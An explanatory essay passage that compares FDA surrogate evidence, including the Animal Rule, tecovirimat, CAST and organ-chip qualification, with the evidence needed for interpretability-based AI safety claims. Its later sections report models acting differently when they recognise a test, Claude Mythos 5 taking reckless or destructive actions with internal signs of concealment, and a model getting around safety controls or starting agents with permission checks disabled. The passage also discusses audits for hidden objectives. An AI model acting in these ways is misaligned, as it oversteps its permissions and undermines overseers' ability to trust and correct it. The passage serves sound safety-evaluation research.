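Even then, the evidence has to show only that the drug is "reasonably likely" to benefit people, according to FDA's *Animal Rule Information*. The developer must still show that the drug is safe in humans, usually by giving it to healthy volunteers. These trials can reveal common side effects but not harms that occur only in people who are poisoned or infected.

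After approval, the developer must run a human study if an attack or outbreak ever makes one feasible and ethical. Patients must be told that the evidence of benefit came from animals, and FDA can restrict who supplies the drug.

### A drug for smallpox

Tecovirimat, a treatment for smallpox, is one example. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, but two laboratories still keep the virus, and governments worry that someone could use it as a weapon. Tecovirimat blocks a protein that the virus needs to spread from cell to cell. Related viruses have nearly the same protein, so researchers had reason to expect the drug to work against all of them.

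Monkeys infected with smallpox become reliably ill only at very high doses. The drug's developer, SIGA Technologies, therefore tested it against monkeypox in monkeys and rabbitpox in rabbits, so the studies used surrogates for both the virus and the patient. In the main studies described on the drug's label, all the placebo animals died. In one rabbit study, nine of ten treated animals survived. Five of six monkeys survived when treatment began four or five days after infection, but only three of six survived when it began on the sixth day.

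The researchers chose a human dose of tecovirimat by comparing drug levels in the blood. Grosenbach and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2018 that rabbits needed four times as much drug per kilogram as monkeys but had less of it in their blood, with an average of 138 nanograms per millilitre at effective doses, compared with 598 in monkeys. The researchers used the monkeys as the more cautious guide and chose a dose that produced an average of 1,270 in humans, about twice the monkeys' level. The FDA reviewed safety data from 359 healthy volunteers and approved the drug in July 2018.

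Smallpox has not returned, so nobody has been able to do the required field study of tecovirimat. But outbreaks of mpox, the human disease caused by monkeypox virus, let researchers test the drug against one of the viruses used in the animal studies. In a trial of 597 patients in the Democratic Republic of Congo, lesions healed no faster with tecovirimat than with placebo. A later international trial had the same result.

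These trials don't show that tecovirimat would fail against smallpox. Researchers injected the monkeys with enough virus to kill them and then measured survival. In the Congolese trial, only 1.7% of patients died, too few to show whether the drug prevents deaths. The patients also started treatment only after falling ill and being diagnosed. Still, the trials are a reason to doubt that a large benefit in monkeys implies a benefit in every human infection with a related virus.

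### Surrogate endpoints

Human trials often use surrogate endpoints, which are measurements, such as blood pressure or tumour size, that researchers use in place of what matters to patients, such as how long they live. These measurements come from the patients themselves, so the uncertain step is inferring how the patients will fare from the measurement, rather than inferring from one species to another.

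In 2023, FDA granted accelerated approval to tofersen, a drug for ALS in people with SOD1 mutations. It based the approval on the drug's lowering of neurofilament, a blood marker of nerve damage, and not on its effect on function. US law allows accelerated approval when a surrogate endpoint is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and FDA can require further trials to confirm the benefit.

The best-known warning about surrogate endpoints comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and many doctors assumed that the drugs they had for suppressing the extra beats would save lives. The CAST researchers first tried the drugs on each patient, and the main comparison included only patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed.

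They then gave these patients a drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). The drugs themselves probably set off fatal rhythms in damaged hearts.

In 1989, the year the first CAST results appeared, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed conditions for a valid surrogate endpoint. In plain words, they are:

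1. The treatment changes the surrogate endpoint.
2. The treatment changes the real outcome.
3. The surrogate endpoint predicts the real outcome.
4. Among patients with the same value of the surrogate endpoint, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. As a formula:

P(outcome | endpoint, treatment) = P(outcome | endpoint)

An invented example shows why it matters. Suppose that without treatment, 200 of 1,000 patients have few extra beats and 800 have many. The risk of death is 2% in the first group and 5% in the second. Two drugs each raise the number with few extra beats to 800, but drug B also adds five percentage points to everyone's risk:

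| | Few extra beats | Many extra beats | Deaths among 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 200 patients, 2% die | 800 patients, 5% die | 44 |
| Drug A | 800 patients, 2% die | 200 patients, 5% die | 26 |
| Drug B | 800 patients, 7% die | 200 patients, 10% die | 76 |

Both drugs suppress extra beats equally well, and extra beats predict death in every row. Only drug A meets the fourth condition, but a trial that measured only heartbeats could not show this difference.

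Researchers can check the fourth condition only with trials that also record deaths, which surrogate endpoints are meant to make unnecessary. Past trials help only if the new drug has no harmful effect that the earlier drugs lacked. Few measurements are likely to capture a treatment's whole effect, so statisticians also use a looser test. They compare many trials to see whether treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate endpoint also have a larger effect on the outcome. This is close to measuring the predictive validity of an animal model.

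### Qualification for one context of use

A surrogate endpoint can be valid for one disease or type of drug and useless for another. FDA's public list of surrogate endpoints therefore specifies the disease, the patients and the way the drug works. FDA similarly requires a statement of what other tools, including cell cultures and computer models, are for and how developers may use them. This statement is called a context of use.

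Qualification is FDA's formal acceptance of a tool for its stated context. A developer submits a letter of intent, then a plan for testing the tool, then the full evidence. According to FDA, any drug developer can then use the qualified tool within that context, generally without FDA reconsidering its suitability. This saves repeated work, but a mistake in the original decision could affect many drugs.

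Developers don't have to seek qualification before using a new method. *FDA draft guidance operationalizes animal testing phaseout*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, distinguishes qualification from validation, which establishes that a method is accurate, reliable and relevant for a specific use. Xtalks' *FDA Sets Framework for Non-Animal Methods in Preclinical Testing* adds that FDA doesn't require full validation before a developer submits results. The developer must still show that the data are reliable and relevant to the question at hand.

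The liver chip made by the Boston company Emulate shows how narrow a context of use can be. The chip contains living human liver cells and is meant to help drug developers predict liver damage. FDA (2024) accepted Emulate's letter of intent to seek qualification, the first accepted for an organ chip. Emulate proposed using the chip to compare compounds with similar structures, one of which is already known to damage patients' livers. Qualification for this use would not show that the chip works for a drug unlike any earlier one.

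Emulate submitted its full evidence in September 2026, and FDA has not announced a decision. The company reports that three laboratories got consistent results with cells from three donors and that repeat studies months apart agreed, which shows that the test is repeatable. Emulate also reports that the test separates harmful compounds from similar safe ones, which is better evidence that it predicts what happens in patients. But some drugs damage the liver in only one patient in thousands, and a test using cells from three donors could easily miss such a reaction.

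### Replacing animal tests

Emulate's application is part of a wider change. FDA's *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies*, published in April 2025, proposed gradually replacing animal safety tests with organ chips, computer models and other laboratory methods. The long-term aim is to make animal studies the exception. FDA started with monoclonal antibodies, the class of drugs to which TGN1412 belonged.

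The FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026) describes the first year's progress. Developers of antibodies for diseases other than cancer used to test them on primates for six months, and a typical programme involved 144 animals. Under draft guidance from December 2025, a three-month study can be enough if the developer adds a risk assessment that draws on several kinds of evidence, and sometimes the developer can omit the primate study. Each kind of evidence can have gaps if the others fill them.

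In March 2026, FDA proposed more general principles in another draft guidance, *General Considerations for the Use of New Approach Methodologies in Drug Development*. Under the draft, a developer should define the context of use, explain the method's relevance to human biology, and show that the method is technically reliable and its results are good enough for the decision at hand. FDA's progress report describes the draft as making methods based on human biology the default, although draft guidance doesn't bind developers or FDA.

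The FDA acknowledges that replacements for animal tests are available for only some kinds of harm. Validated alternatives exist for skin allergies and for impurities that cause mutations, but not for harm to a developing fetus or harm from long-term use. The difference makes sense because scientists know the main steps by which a chemical causes a skin allergy and can test several of them separately, whereas long-term harm can start in almost any organ and spread to others.

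Some of FDA's arguments for the change are weaker than they look. In its progress report, FDA emphasises that over 90% of drugs that appear safe in animals never win approval. But many of these drugs fail because they don't work, and a better safety test wouldn't have prevented those failures. FDA also counts its first qualified AI tool as an achievement, but that tool helps pathologists score liver biopsies from patients in clinical trials and doesn't replace an animal test.

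FDA also argues that laboratory tests on human blood and immune cells can now predict reactions like the one to TGN1412. The title of the study it cites calls tests on whole blood "poorly predictive" of that reaction, though other versions of the test may work better.

### The rules at the end of 2026

Congress had already removed the main legal obstacle to replacing animal tests in December 2022, when it changed the requirement for "animal" tests before human trials to one for "nonclinical" tests, which may or may not involve animals. FDA's regulations kept the old wording for almost four years. On 21 September 2026, FDA (2026) issued a rule to change them, but said that animal studies remain acceptable and the standard of evidence stays the same.

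That rule was not yet in force in early December. Rise for Animals, a group that campaigns against animal research, reports in *FDA Wants to Drop “Animal” from Its Rules. Let’s Lock It In* (2026) that the public could comment until 7 December and that the rule could take effect on 4 February 2027 at the earliest. If FDA received significant objections, it would withdraw the rule and then go through the slower standard process.

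A law could make the change harder to reverse. The Senate passed a bill in December 2025 and the House passed its own version in July 2026, but by the end of September they had not agreed on a single text. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FDA Modernization Act 3.0* (2026) would give FDA a year to replace the word "animal" in 21 listed sections of its regulations. None of those sections belongs to the Animal Rule, which concerns proof that a drug works. FDA would also have to change any other section necessary for consistency with the 2022 law, but that law concerns the evidence needed to begin human trials.

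Rise for Animals objects that FDA still applies a double standard, because new methods must pass validation while animal tests never had to. The complaint is partly fair, since researchers have seldom measured how well particular animal models predict human results. But accepting new methods without validation would repeat that mistake. FDA encourages drug developers to submit results from new methods alongside their animal data. Once those drugs have completed human trials, researchers could compare how often each method failed to predict the human results.

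## What a safety claim about a deployed model needs from surrogate evidence

The FDA judges a tool against a stated context of use, because evidence that is good enough for one purpose may be too weak for another. The evidence needed for a claim about an AI model also depends on how the claim will be used. Someone who says that researchers have found the mechanism behind a model's refusals might be offering a hypothesis or promising how the model will treat every future request.

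### Four claims about one mechanism

Suppose a chat model refuses to help people make weapons. In a surrogate, researchers find features that respond to dangerous requests and promote refusal. They could then make any of four claims about the deployed model, each harder to support than the one above it:

| Claim about the deployed model | What the surrogate can contribute | What to test on the deployed model |
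|---|---|---|
| It may have a mechanism like this | Enough evidence by itself | Nothing yet |
| The mechanism contributes to its refusals on these prompts | The features to test | Whether suppressing those features weakens the refusals |
| The mechanism will govern its refusals on new inputs | Predictions of where the mechanism should fail | Fresh inputs like those users send, plus the cases where the surrogate predicts failure |
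| It has no hidden mechanism that switches refusal off | An estimate of how often the search method finds such mechanisms | The same search, along with deliberate attempts to break the safeguards |

A finding in an open model or a replacement model is enough to claim that a mechanism may exist in the deployed model. To claim that it does exist, researchers have to look inside the deployed model itself, and what they find there can still mislead them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish information that a network represents from information that it uses. In human vision, researchers can tell what kind of object a person is looking at from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will classify the object. Similarly, a small classifier might detect that a request is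 dangerous from activity in a layer that has no influence on whether the model refuses.

To show that the mechanism contributes, researchers have to intervene on it, but an intervention can overstate or understate the contribution. When scientists suddenly silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing is disrupted at once, yet after permanent damage to the same region, the bird recovers its song. The sudden silencing also upsets other circuits, so it overstates what the region itself does. In language models, later parts of the model sometimes compensate when researchers disable an attention head, so the test understates what the head did.

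Hu and colleagues therefore recommend predicting what else should change and what should stay the same. If the features detect danger, suppressing them should weaken later features that promote refusal, without affecting the model's understanding of the chemistry in the request. Suppressing an equal number of randomly chosen features should have much less effect. Researchers should run these tests with attention unfrozen, and with the instructions and tools that the product uses.

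Success on one set of prompts doesn't establish that the mechanism will work on others. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls an explanation faithful only over a stated range of data, where its intermediate values closely match the model's own. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind researchers spent months identifying the components involved in one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. For refusals, the new inputs include strange ones, like the scrambled malware request whose refusal Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace.

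### What 300 clean tests show

Suppose researchers test the refusal mechanism on 300 new dangerous requests. A test passes if the model refuses and stops refusing when they suppress the features. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance that all 300 pass is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of a clean run is 4.9%. A clean run is even less likely at any higher rate, so the researchers can put the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean tests.

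A 1% limit on the failure rate may not be very reassuring, because it still allows 10,000 failures in a million dangerous requests. To lower the limit to one in a million, researchers would need about three million tests without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If the researchers wrote 30 requests and reworded each one ten ways, the 300 tests might provide little more evidence than 30 independent tests, and the limit would rise to about 9.5%.

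The requests must also be representative of those the model will receive. Suppose the model fails only on requests written in an unusual code, which make up 1% of dangerous requests. A random sample of 300 dangerous requests would contain about three of these, and about one sample in 20 would contain none.

A surrogate can help most with claims about new inputs by showing researchers which ones to test. If a replacement model has large error terms on coded requests, or its graph suggests that the danger features don't respond to them, researchers can test 300 coded requests directly. Finding no failures would put the failure rate for that group below about 1%, so these failures would affect at most 0.01% of all dangerous requests. They would still need random tests to find failures that the surrogate didn't predict. They also couldn't assume that coded requests would stay rare, because people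 trying to get past the safeguards would send more of them once such requests worked.

### What a clean audit shows

It is harder to show that a dangerous mechanism is absent, because a search can miss it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. An audit catches a share s of real cases and never raises a false alarm. If the prior chance is π, the chance that remains after a clean audit is:

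π(1 − s) / (π(1 − s) + 1 − π)

If 100 of 1,000 such models have a hidden objective, an audit that catches 90% of them and correctly clears the other 900 models will clear 910 in total, of which 10 (about 1.1%) have a hidden objective. An audit that catches only 30% and clears the same 900 will clear 970, of which 70 (about 7.2%) have a hidden objective, not much lower than the 10% before the audit.

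The table gives the remaining chance for other starting points:

| Chance before the audit | Audit catches 30% | Audit catches 50% | Audit catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 7.2% | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 41% | 33% | 9% |

False alarms would make little difference to these figures. If the audit wrongly flagged 20% of the honest models, the 1.1% would rise to 1.4% and the 7.2% to 8.9%. False alarms would matter much more for a flagged model, since at that rate, even with the better audit, only a third of flagged models would have a hidden objective.

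Nobody can measure the starting chance that the model has a fault, so a developer should report the result for several values. The detection rate has to come from model organisms, and it varies with how researchers train them. Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator agent found the planted behaviour in 51% of runs on one kind of model organism and 22% on another. If the starting chance is 10%, a search that finds nothing would lower it to 5.2% at the first rate and 8.0% at the second. A developer who doesn't know which kind the deployed model resembles should use the lower detection rate, and even that could be too high if a real fault is harder to find than the planted ones.

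Combining methods helps only if they miss different cases. Two independent methods that each catch 30% would together catch 51%, and it would take seven such methods to match one that catches 90%.

The same arithmetic applies to a search that covers only part of a model. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, imagine researchers who report finding no deception circuit after examining 30% of a model's computations. If such a circuit is equally likely to be anywhere in the model, and the researchers never miss one in the part they examine, their detection rate is 30%. If they instead examine 30% of a surrogate that reproduces only 60% of such circuits, the rate falls to 18%, and a search that finds nothing lowers the probability of a deception circuit only from the starting 10% to 8.4%.

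Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state what they searched. For example, a researcher could report finding no deception circuit among the parts with the top 10% of attribution scores, rather than claiming the model has none. This wording prevents an overstatement, but a reader still needs the search's detection rate to know how much the search reduces the risk.

### Grading a well-studied circuit

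Several groups have proposed criteria for judging claims about mechanisms, and they all discuss the same circuit in GPT-2. The circuit completes sentences like Venkatesh's "When Ann and Tom left, Tom gave the key to". In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads that seem to do this together. On their account, some heads detect that "Tom" appears twice, others steer attention away from that name, and the rest copy "Ann" to the output.

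*Case Study*, which applies a framework for mechanistic validity, calls this the most thoroughly analysed circuit in the field. It grades the claim on five kinds of validity, several of which come from other sciences:

| Kind of validity | Grade | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Partial | The heads' weights fit their supposed roles, but nobody has tested whether the same heads also do related tasks |
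| Internal | Causally suggestive | Removing the heads hurts performance and the heads work alone, but there is no test of what else their removal damages |
| External | Weak | The evidence covers one small model and sentences written from templates |
| Measurement | Partial | The heads do much better than random ones, but the scores have no confidence intervals |
| Interpretive | Strong | The account is coherent, although other sets of heads may do the task about as well |

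The best-studied circuit in a small model from 2019 has an overall grade of "Causally suggestive, approaching Mechanistically supported". A claim about a refusal mechanism in a much larger model is therefore unlikely to reach "Mechanistically supported".

*Case Study* also shows that how complete a circuit looks can depend heavily on how researchers switch off the rest of the model. The 26 heads recover 87% of GPT-2's preference for the right name when the rest of the model is set to its average activity, but the figure can fall below 50% with other methods. A developer could therefore make a circuit look nearly complete or mostly inadequate through the choice of method.

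The grading itself contains a slip of this kind. It first gives 87% as the performance of the heads alone, then uses the same figure for the loss when someone removes them. Barez and colleagues define these as separate scores:

sufficiency = performance of the circuit alone / performance of the whole model

necessity = 1 − (performance without the circuit / performance of the whole model)

Suppose a model scores 100 on a task, one of its circuits scores 87 alone, and the model still scores 40 with that circuit removed because other parts take over. The circuit's sufficiency is 0.87 and its necessity is 0.60. The difference matters most for safety when developers want to remove a dangerous ability. They might remove a circuit that is sufficient for the ability and leave a model that can still do the same thing using its other parts.

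A third score, specificity, is the circuit's effect on the target behaviour divided by its total effect on all the behaviours tested. If removing a refusal circuit changes refusal by 6 points and three other abilities by 2, 1 and 1 points, its specificity is 6/10. This score depends on which other abilities the researchers test, and a circuit would look perfectly specific if they picked only tasks the circuit doesn't affect.

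Barez and colleagues propose these scores as part of a wider plan to evaluate interpretability in five ways. They ask whether a method's importance scores match the effects of real interventions, how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, whether the finding survives a new training run or reworded prompts, whether the mechanism causes the behaviour, and whether the explanation helps people. Researchers can measure the last by comparing how well people with and without the explanation predict the model's behaviour on new inputs. This test comes closest to checking the claim that a mechanism will govern new inputs, but those inputs still have to resemble real use.

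### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that such scores can support a causal claim only if researchers also state the assumptions that connect the two. Economists routinely do this when they claim that a policy caused an effect. Interpretability researchers commonly assume that an intervention affects only the route under study. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues found that this assumption can fail. Changing what seemed to be the right direction in a model's vectors produced the expected behaviour, but so did changing a different direction at right angles to it.

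Lin and Liu want researchers to state in a paper's abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, and list the assumptions. Researchers should then test each core assumption or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumption failed.

In the Dallas example, the claim is that features for Texas help Claude answer "Austin", and the strategy is to test this by changing those features in Claude itself. One assumption is that the vector from the transcoder changes only what Claude uses to represent Texas. Another is that freezing attention doesn't affect the result, which researchers could test by repeating the experiment without freezing it. The last is that the change doesn't open a route that Claude wasn't using. If it does, the experiment shows how Claude can reach an answer but not how it reached "Austin".

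To find out how often researchers state such assumptions, Lin and Liu examined ten papers. None had a section on these assumptions, and five, including Dunefsky and colleagues' paper on transcoders, treated a score such as faithfulness as causal support without separating the two. In a second audit, of 30 papers, between 19 and 26 did the same, depending on how the auditors resolved disagreements. Neither audit shows how common the problem is, because the first used hand-picked papers and the second covered only abstracts and basic details, which can't show whether a paper states its assumptions later.

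### What the criteria leave open

The proposals are mostly untested. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds need calibration and that nobody has turned the five dimensions into shared benchmarks. Lin and Liu offer templates for several methods but no evidence that papers using them reach more reliable conclusions. They also acknowledge that the sections could become boilerplate. *Case Study* grades only one circuit, so it can't show whether claims with better grades are more likely to hold. Researchers could find out by grading many published claims and then trying to replicate them, much as Ferreira and colleagues suggested for FIMD.

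Even a careful explanation can be incomplete. In 2023, researchers proposed an algorithm to explain how small networks solve problems in group theory, a branch of algebra. In 2024, another team argued that this account was incomplete and offered a different one. In 2025, a third team showed that both were incomplete and proposed a broader account that included them.

The hardest open question for surrogates is what evidence would be enough to conclude that a mechanism in an interpretable substitute is also in the original. Barez and colleagues call this the proxy fidelity problem. They suggest, among other things, swapping intermediate values in both models and comparing the responses, as Méloux and colleagues did with their small network. Researchers could also train the substitute to pass this test. Passing it would be stronger evidence than matching outputs, but two different algorithms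 passed it in that network.

They also suggest a mathematical limit on how much the two models' mechanisms can differ, given how accurately one reconstructs the other. Accuracy alone can't provide such a limit, because the XOR lookup table was perfectly accurate and still left out a step. Any useful limit would need a further condition, such as matching responses to changes inside the model.

### Interpretability in a developer's safety assessment

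Anthropic now uses interpretability in the safety assessments it publishes with its models. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) was the first to include tools from mechanistic interpretability. Anthropic experimented with attribution graphs in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes analyses of the model's internals in its section on the reliability of the alignment assessment. Fable and Mythos have the same weights, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in areas such as biology. Unless otherwise noted, the evaluations used the final versions, so they tested the released model rather than an earlier or smaller one.

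The evidence still depended on surrogates in other ways. The audits were automated, so their transcripts stood in for conversations with real users. The tools for reading a model's internals can also be surrogates. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's work on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer of a version saved late in training. It used gradients, which estimate the effect of a small change without making it, to find the features that mattered. Such a tool could miss a mechanism in another layer or one that later training had altered.

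One use of these methods is to detect when a model treats a situation as a test. For each audit transcript, an investigator uses interpretability tools to examine the model's internal states, and a judge gives a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings link the model's recognition of a test to a particular choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the November card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In those results, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

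This is fairly good evidence that the model represents that it is being tested. It is weaker evidence that this representation changes its behaviour, because a judge who sees a link between an internal state and a choice hasn't shown that the model would have chosen differently without that state. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changes, or in which direction. To measure this, researchers could suppress the relevant internal states, rerun the same audits and compare the rates of misbehaviour.

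The result also weakens claims about new inputs. Suppose 300 audits found no misbehaviour, but in 43% of them the model recognised the test and behaved differently as a result. Excluding those leaves 171 audits and raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.7%, even assuming the remaining audits resemble real use.

Interpretability also gave Anthropic evidence about why a model misbehaved, which tests of outputs alone would have missed. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internal states indicated it was aware the actions were transgressive. *Section 4a*, another unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview assessment, describes internal signs of rule-breaking and concealment even when the model's written reasoning contained none.

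A feature that is active when a model conceals its actions might also be active when the model reads about someone hiding evidence. Researchers could compare the two situations, then suppress the feature and see whether the model stops concealing its actions. Without such tests, the feature is better evidence that the model represents concealment than that it intends to conceal something.

In the September card, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". It attributed the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so model behaviour outside the planned tests changed the overall judgement. Anthropic also monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found that the model worked around safety controls or started other agents with permission checks disabled in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. This evidence came from real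 use, although staff may not use the model as customers do.

Outside evaluators may have to work with a less exact copy of the deployed model. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed how well Mythos 5.2 could do AI research. Its observations date from 23 September and concern a version it elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November, almost seven weeks later. Anyone who applies METR's findings to the released model must assume that any later training made no important difference.

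### Hypotheses or part of the safety argument

Developers sometimes write an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Some researchers would use surrogates in it only to suggest what to test. An AI Frontiers article argues that an explanation simple enough for people to understand must leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. It favors studying broad patterns of activity across many neurons over tracing individual mechanisms.

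Unusual cases are a strong reason not to trust a simplified model to predict every input. But 300 random tests also miss rare failures, and methods that study broad patterns leave out detail. A surrogate that shows where its errors are large can at least help researchers find some of the cases it explains badly.

These tools may also add little in practice. Barez and colleagues report that activation oracles and similar tools have not yet clearly improved the performance of auditing agents. If an agent finds as many faults by talking to the model as it does with these tools, a developer can't count the search of the model's internals as a second line of evidence.

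When the claim is that a mechanism contributes to a behaviour, surrogates mainly supply hypotheses. Once researchers have confirmed the effect by experiment in the deployed model, the claim rests on that experiment, and the evidence would be just as strong if they had found the mechanism by luck.

By contrast, a claim that a dangerous mechanism is absent has to rest partly on evidence from model organisms, because a clean search means little without a detection rate, and researchers can estimate that rate only on models whose faults they already know. FDA's Animal Rule similarly accepts animal evidence because the direct test is impossible, but it also requires an understanding of the mechanism and usually results from more than one species. The equivalent for an audit would be a good detection rate on model organisms that different teams had built in different ways, including at least some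 built by a process close to the deployed model's own training.

The evidence a developer needs also depends on the decision. A worrying result in a surrogate can justify delaying a release, because if the result is wrong, the developer has only lost some time and done further testing. If a reassuring result is wrong, the developer could release a dangerous model.

Suppose a developer wants to claim that a clean audit lowers the chance of a hidden objective from 10% to below 2%. The audit would have to catch at least 82% of real cases. Sheshadri and colleagues' agent fell well short of that on both kinds of organism, so a clean result from it would not support the claim. The developer would need a better audit, independent evidence for a lower starting chance, or safeguards that limit the harm a hidden objective could cause.
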